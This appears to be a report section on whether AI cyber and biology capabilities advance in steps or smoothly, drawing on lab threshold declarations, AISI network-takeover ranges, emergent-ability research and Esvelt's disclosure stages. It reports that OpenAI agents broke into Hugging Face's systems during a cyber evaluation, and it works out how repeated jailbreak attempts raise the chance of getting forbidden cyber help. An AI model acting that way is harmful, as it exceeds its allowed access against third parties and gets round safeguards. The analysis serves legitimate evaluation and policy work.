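On 7 August, before it was sure about Astra, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for risky actions. At release, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the new safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

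An ordinary customer might therefore get less help with an attack from Astra than from its weaker predecessor. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Repeated attempts narrow the gap. If each attempt were independent, which is unlikely, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once about 59% of the time with Astra and almost always with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would still give less help, so help to the public can fall in a step while capability rises.

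The declaration caused only part of OpenAI's slowdown. The company also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. Astra was not involved.

The safeguards took time to build, so the step comes when they take effect. OpenAI commits to start work on them once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, and it described its preparations for High in biology a month before it declared ChatGPT agent High. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company decided to implement ASL-3 when its newest model still didn't need it. Preparing early is sensible, but it means that the date of a declaration depends partly on when the safeguards are ready.

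OpenAI's 2025 framework tells the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Saying that it "cannot rule out" Critical did not formally trigger that halt. OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. This sequence is consistent with an honest investigation that took 25 days, but also with a company that preferred not to declare Critical until it could keep working. Publishing the test results with the dates staff obtained them would help outsiders tell which happened.

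A company can also lower its safeguards without any change in its model. OpenAI allows itself to adjust them if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers altogether. Since February 2026, it has relied on regular reports in which it makes an overall case for the safety of its models, and its assessment of Mythos Preview put less weight on ruling levels in or out (see *Section 2*). This approach should produce fewer artificial steps, but it leaves more to the company's discretion, and outsiders no longer have a date on which to check whether the company did what it promised.

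Anthropic acknowledges another drawback of precautionary declarations. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too. But it could mostly say only that it couldn't rule out the danger, and it found this uncertainty a weak argument for asking others to take expensive measures.

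## Whether the record is stepwise or smooth

A risk declaration has only two values, so it can only change in a jump. Many of the tests behind these declarations are also pass/fail, such as whether a model takes over a simulated network. Pass/fail scoring explains some of the sudden advances since 2023, but a few remain after allowing for it.

### How a 32-step task turns gradual gains into a jump

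To finish AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones", a model must complete all 32 steps. If it had a 95% chance of completing each step, regardless of how it did on the others, it would finish about 19% (0.95³²) of its runs.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 | 99% |
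| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 | 71% |
| 95% | 19.4% | 15.3 | 12% |
| 99% | 72.5% | 27.2 | Almost zero |

As the chance of success at each step rises from 80% to 90%, the finishing rate stays near zero, and ten attempts would usually all fail. A smaller gain, from 95% to 99%, raises the finishing rate from about one run in five to almost three in four. A tester who counted only finished runs would report years of no progress and then a breakthrough, even though the average number of steps completed rose throughout.

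Counting steps doesn't fully settle how large each improvement was. Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% adds ten points and halves the failures. Raising it from 90% to 99% adds only nine points but cuts failures from one step in ten to one in a hundred. Which release looks unusual can therefore depend on which reasonable graded scale is used.

The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which they aren't in a real attack. A model can often retry a failed step. If a model with a 90% chance per step got a second, independent try at each step, its chance per step would rise to 99% and its finishing rate from 3.4% to 72.5%. Larger token budgets allow such retries, although a model that lacks the skill for a step will mostly fail it again.

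The simple formula underestimates how often a model finishes when its success rate per step varies between runs. If a model had a 99% chance of completing each step in half its runs and a 91% chance in the other half, its average would still be 95%, but it would finish about 39% of runs instead of 19%.

Steps can also differ in difficulty. If 31 steps were easy and the model managed the remaining one only 3% of the time, it would finish 3% of runs. A successor that had learned that step would finish nearly all of them. The jump would reflect a real improvement, but only in one skill.

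Results on "The Last Ones" suggest that its steps differ in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model with that average would finish about 22% of its runs, but Opus 4.6 finished none. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies about 46%, but it finished three runs in ten. AISI made too few attempts for either gap to be conclusive, but both are consistent with a hard stretch past the halfway point, which Mythos Preview's failed runs also suggested.

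### The argument that leaps come from the metric

Machine-learning researchers were already arguing about sudden jumps before AISI tested models on these ranges. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that these jumps mostly come from how researchers score answers. They used the same multiplication, with tokens in place of attack steps. If a test counts a sum as correct only when every token of the answer is correct, a steady rise in accuracy per token produces a sudden rise in correct sums. They acknowledged in a footnote that tokens are not independent.

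"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using two kinds of arithmetic and OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Marking each answer right or wrong made the largest model seem to acquire the ability suddenly. Marking the same answers by how many tokens were wrong showed performance improving smoothly with size. With more test questions, the smaller models, which had appeared unable to do the arithmetic, performed better than chance.

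Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests on which other researchers had reported many jumps. Two pass-or-fail metrics accounted for more than 92% of those jumps. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when they switched to a score that gives credit for assigning a higher probability to the right answer. They also created jumps in image-processing models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

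This is strong evidence that scoring can create a jump, and that it probably created most of those on BIG-Bench, but it does not show that every jump is an artefact. Of several replies from critics, the most relevant to attacks is Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). It describes an athlete whose jump height rises steadily with training, while her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Measuring jump height explains the sharp rise, but the hurdle is still real. Many useful tasks are like the hurdle, because one wrong step ruins the result.

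Windows on Theory adds that people often can't break a hard task into simpler parts until someone has solved it. Even an exact forecast of a model's average error might therefore not show which new tasks it could do. AISI's "Zero Energy" range is an example, because it had no planted route whose steps could be counted in advance.

Another reply, described in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), is to plot ability against pre-training loss instead of size. Pre-training loss is a model's average error in predicting its training text. On this account, performance improves sharply once the loss falls below a critical level, whichever metric researchers use. That could help developers anticipate jumps, but outsiders could do the same only if developers published the loss.

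*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that appear together on several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. The objection about pass-or-fail scoring doesn't apply to these measures, but the finding is weak evidence about hacking or biology because the models were small and the measures describe only the text they wrote.

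*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps in performance but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that forecasters of attacks should track partial progress, because a model that is close to succeeding can still score zero, just as earlier models did. But the harm depends largely on whole successes, as their critics rightly point out, so smooth underlying progress does little to help a company whose network a model can suddenly take over.

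The BIG-Bench result is also limited in scope. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes within one family, whereas the releases since 2023 differ in training methods and tools as well. A new training method could produce a real jump that a comparison by size would not show.

### The same correction applied to virology

The same multiplication applies to the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), where one wrong selection loses the mark. If each question had six statements and the test-taker judged each one independently, the virologists' average score of 22.1% would mean they judged about 78% of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% would mean about 87%.

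The per-statement figures are only illustrative, because the real questions have between four and ten statements, but they make o3's lead over the virologists look much smaller. Its published score was twice theirs, while its per-statement accuracy was nine points higher. The four published model scores from June 2024 to April 2025 convert to roughly 80%, 83%, 85% and 87% per statement, and they rise steadily on either scale.

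Anthropic's trial with biologists shows the opposite problem, in which pass-or-fail scoring hides progress. The average number of critical failures more than halved, but every protocol with a published count still had at least one.

### Other features of the tests that create steps

Along with pass-or-fail scoring, small test size can make smooth progress look stepwise, because a small test can't distinguish a low success rate from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution, and it limits how low a success rate can be detected in any range result based on ten attempts.

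A benchmark can hide a jump in capability when models score near its maximum. Early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 used several such benchmarks, so the two models looked about equally good at hacking. According to Epoch AI, large differences in their ability to exploit known weaknesses became visible only after researchers released harder benchmarks. A reader who dated the improvement by the harder benchmarks would have placed it weeks too late.

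A token budget also acts as a pass mark. If a model needs 3 million tokens for a task, it fails every time under AISI's cap of 2.5 million. A successor that needs 2.4 million, only a fifth less, passes. If many tasks in a suite need similar numbers of tokens, a modest gain in efficiency can turn many failures into successes in a single release.

Missing models have a similar effect. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had four sizes, and the largest was about 26 times the size of the next, so any gradual change between the two would look like a leap. Epoch AI found the same problem with Mythos Preview, which had an early version very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April 2026. Leaving out the early version hides an intermediate stage and makes the April version look like a single leap.

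Steady growth in an ability can produce a first success that sounds like a step. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported the first completion of an expert-level cyber task and a two-year rise in success on apprentice-level tasks. Both results could reflect the same steady growth.

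In human trials, testing for statistical significance can make steady growth in uplift look like a step. Suppose 5% of a control group succeeds, and each new model adds 5 percentage points, raising the rate to 10%, 15% and then 20%. With 100 people in each group, the chance of a significant result rises from roughly 27% to 66% to 90%. The trials would probably report "no significant uplift" for the first model and "significant uplift" by the third. The conclusions could change in the same way between the planning trials of 2024 and the larger effects reported in 2026, even if uplift had grown steadily.

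The actual biology trials are harder to compare than that example because their participants, tasks and scoring differ. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* proposes checking separately whether the participants fit a defined group, whether the scenarios cover the relevant threats, and whether access to a model significantly improves the plans. This would make future trials more comparable, but because the last check is a significance test, trials that followed the framework could still make steady growth in uplift look like a step.

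### Jumps that remain

The first candidate for a step is the faster growth in AISI's cyber time horizon after reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The doubling time fell from an estimated 8 months to 4.7. The evidence supports a change in slope better than a jump between two models. Over 15 months, a horizon that doubles every 8 months grows about 3.7-fold, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 9-fold. That gap builds up gradually, and part of it comes from the later starting date.

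Spring 2026 is a better candidate for a step. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trend, and Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of schedule on Epoch AI's cyber index. All-or-nothing scoring can't easily explain this, because parts of the index give partial credit. It includes the average number of steps completed on AISI's ranges, and ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks behind the rise, awards marks for each of 16 levels of control that a model gains over a browser component. But other parts of the index count only complete successes.

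Mythos Preview's estimated seven-month lead over the earlier trend is a moderate jump. In April, the model reached a level that the trend would have reached around November, though the true lead could be as short as three months.

The jump also covered only part of what an attacker needs, since Epoch AI found clear evidence of a leap in exploiting known weaknesses but not in finding new ones. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had put up to $100 million of model usage into the search, so more spending could explain much of the increase. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had reportedly already scanned with several AI tools.

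If progress jumped once and then returned to its earlier rate, the lead over the old trend would stay at about 7 months, whereas a new, faster trend would make it grow. Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, which suggests that the lead did not grow much in the first two months.

### How much of the "Zero Energy" contrast is a step

The sharpest contrast in the record is on "Zero Energy", where GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the difference but can't fully explain it. If the range had 32 equally difficult steps, raising the success rate from 5% to 90% would still require the failure rate per step to fall from about 9% to 0.3%, a factor of more than 25.

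Retries might account for some of that, because a model that can test hypotheses and repair its own tools benefits more from trying again. If GPT-5.6 Sol instead lacked one essential skill, a much narrower improvement would have been enough. Either explanation would involve a real change in ability.

Irregular, which tested both models in collaboration with OpenAI, found large but less absolute differences between them. On its benchmark of real software and devices, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Neither solved any in the hardest group. On CyScenarioBench, which has ten multi-stage attack scenarios, average success rose from 27% to 59%.

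Epoch AI lists CyScenarioBench scores for other developers' models, including 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, and it confirmed with Irregular that the results it collected from different developers were comparable. The best published score rose by 7.5 points between April and June 2026 and by about 22 points between June and September. The second rise was roughly twice as fast per month, so progress probably did speed up again with GPT-6 Astra. However, three scores on ten scenarios are thin evidence, and a scenario counts only if the model completes it.

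The same figures show a weakness in the "Zero Energy" comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than Mythos 5, so it was probably not the strongest hacking model available before Astra. If AISI had tested Mythos 5 on "Zero Energy" and it had succeeded in some runs, the improvement would look more gradual. AISI plans to test models from other companies, which would help address this weakness.

The "Zero Energy" range was also new, so there is no earlier trend to compare the result with. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying that the range "was solved the first time we used it". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That is probably true, but the comparison uses two different ranges, and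 AISI had planted a path in only one of them.

### Who holds which view

AISI has moved towards the view that progress has accelerated. In one publication, it described its own results as showing a "notable step-up" in recent models. In May 2026, it wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether the step-change marked a new pace of progress. By December, according to The Straits Times, it called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow. The December statement is reasonable as a description of 2026 but weaker as a forecast, because a lack of evidence for a slowdown is not evidence that the pace will last.

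Others thought the spring models were roughly on trend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, titled one section of *The AI Security Landscape* "Frontier AI Capabilities Remain on Trend". Its examples include Mythos completing every Cybench task and GPT-5.5 solving an AISI range. These milestones are impressive, but they can't show on their own whether a model is on trend or ahead of it.

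Gary Marcus, who had criticised OpenAI's statistics in 2024, argued that Mythos was near trend on a general index of model ability. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding because cyber skills are a small part of what a general index measures, so a model could be far above trend at exploiting software and near trend overall. The cyber index is the more relevant of the two for judging cyber risk.

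The evidence suggests that cyber progress was mostly continuous, sped up after late 2024, and included a moderate jump in spring 2026 and probably another in September. None of the biology series shows a comparable jump, though they contain fewer models and the trials changed more between releases.

### Esvelt's four stages

Some researchers have a different reason to expect steps in biology, since what a model reveals may depend on who is asking. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) proposes four stages of disclosure for threats that are not yet public.

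| Stage | Who could learn of the new threat from the model | Model Esvelt placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody, because even an expert who knows the threat can't get the model to reason about it correctly | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| 2 | Only an expert who already knows about it | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 3 | An expert who doesn't know about it | None yet |
| 4 | A person without training | None yet |

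Esvelt had an unusual opportunity to test this in December 2024, when he and other scientists were about to publish a 299-page report warning that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic. These hypothetical organisms would be made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Until the report came out, its reasoning was unavailable to the models and to most biologists, so a model could not answer correctly by simply repeating it.

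Esvelt recruited 12 people with graduate training in biology and gave them an hour to predict what would happen if someone released such bacteria. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two used only web search. A version of Sonnet graded the answers against the report's conclusions. The group with the model averaged 28 out of 100, and the group without it averaged 43. A 2010 magazine article, which Esvelt used as a baseline for public information, scored 36.

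Esvelt then questioned the models himself, trying not to reveal anything. Sonnet's summary of the conversation scored 80, and the smaller Haiku model's scored 5. Haiku's replies repeatedly included the claim that the bacteria could not survive.

The difference between 28 and 80 arose even though the biologists used the same model as Esvelt. They mostly accepted its first, mistaken objections. Scale AI's novices had a similar problem, often doing worse with the models than the models could do alone. In both cases, users who could judge the answers better would have gained more from the same model.

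The trial is much weaker as evidence of stages. The web-only group had two people, so a standard rank test could have found a significant difference only if both had scored above all ten of the others, or both below all ten. Esvelt acknowledged that he could have unintentionally revealed more to Sonnet than to Haiku. He also compared a larger model with a smaller one, rather than an earlier generation with a later one, so he did not observe any model move from one stage to the next. He tested only one threat, which all the report's authors had doubted at first.

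Esvelt writes that people's skill is continuous, that models presumably improve along a gradient, and that the stages are convenient divisions. He expects a model's stage to vary by threat and thinks a model could go from Stage 1 to Stage 3 in a single generation.

His stages are therefore thresholds, like those in the companies' policies, but there are more of them and they come earlier. They would be useful mainly as a warning. If Stage 2 usually came a generation or more before Stage 3, experts who privately know of a threat could test each new model and give its developer time to add safeguards. If models often skip Stage 2, the warning would come too late. Two models are far too few to show which is more likely.

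Later tests have not settled the question. OpenAI's two outside experts found that GPT-6.2 struggled to devise a novel threat, which suggests that some models of late 2026 were still well short of Stage 4. But this is weak evidence about Stage 3, because OpenAI chose experts with unusual knowledge.

### The cases side by side

For each case, the table gives the shape the headline result suggests, the shape on a graded scale where one exists, and the design feature that most affects whether the record looks stepwise or smooth. The VCT conversion is the six-statement illustration above.

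| Case | Headline measure | Apparent shape | Shape on a graded scale | Design feature responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trials, 2023–2024 | Significant uplift or not | Flat, no effect shown | Small gains or losses, too uncertain to form a trend | Small groups and strict significance tests |
| VCT | Questions answered perfectly | Models reach twice the virologists' score | Steady, from about 80% to 87% of statements | One wrong selection loses the whole mark |
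| Scale AI's novices | Accuracy with and without models | Large uplift in a single trial | Gain also appears with credit for near misses, but there is no series | Control scores near the floor |
| Active Site's laboratory trial | Completing all three core tasks | No uplift | Perhaps 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a wide interval | Few people could finish all three |
| Anthropic's virus protocols | Protocols free of critical failures | No working protocol reported | Average failures fall from 9.6 to 4.3 | One failure ruins a protocol, and conditions changed between trials |
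| AISI's isolated cyber tasks | Time horizon | Faster growth, then two models far above trend | Bend after late 2024, moderate jump in spring 2026 on Epoch AI's index | Token cap, starting date and too few long tasks |
| "The Last Ones" | Complete takeovers | None, then 3 runs in 10 | Average steps rise from 16 to 22, faster than before | A run must complete all 32 steps |
| "Zero Energy" | Complete takeovers | None, then every completed run | No step counts, but 27% to 59% on CyScenarioBench | New range, one older model for comparison and an unintended head start |
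| RAND's hacking challenges | Challenges solved | Almost nobody finishes the harder chains, then a model solves everything | None | Newer models, agents and the removal of people all came at once |
| Developers' declarations | Threshold reached or not | Sudden change of status | Varies, from no visible break for Claude Opus 4 to a marked one for GPT-6 Astra | Only two possible values |
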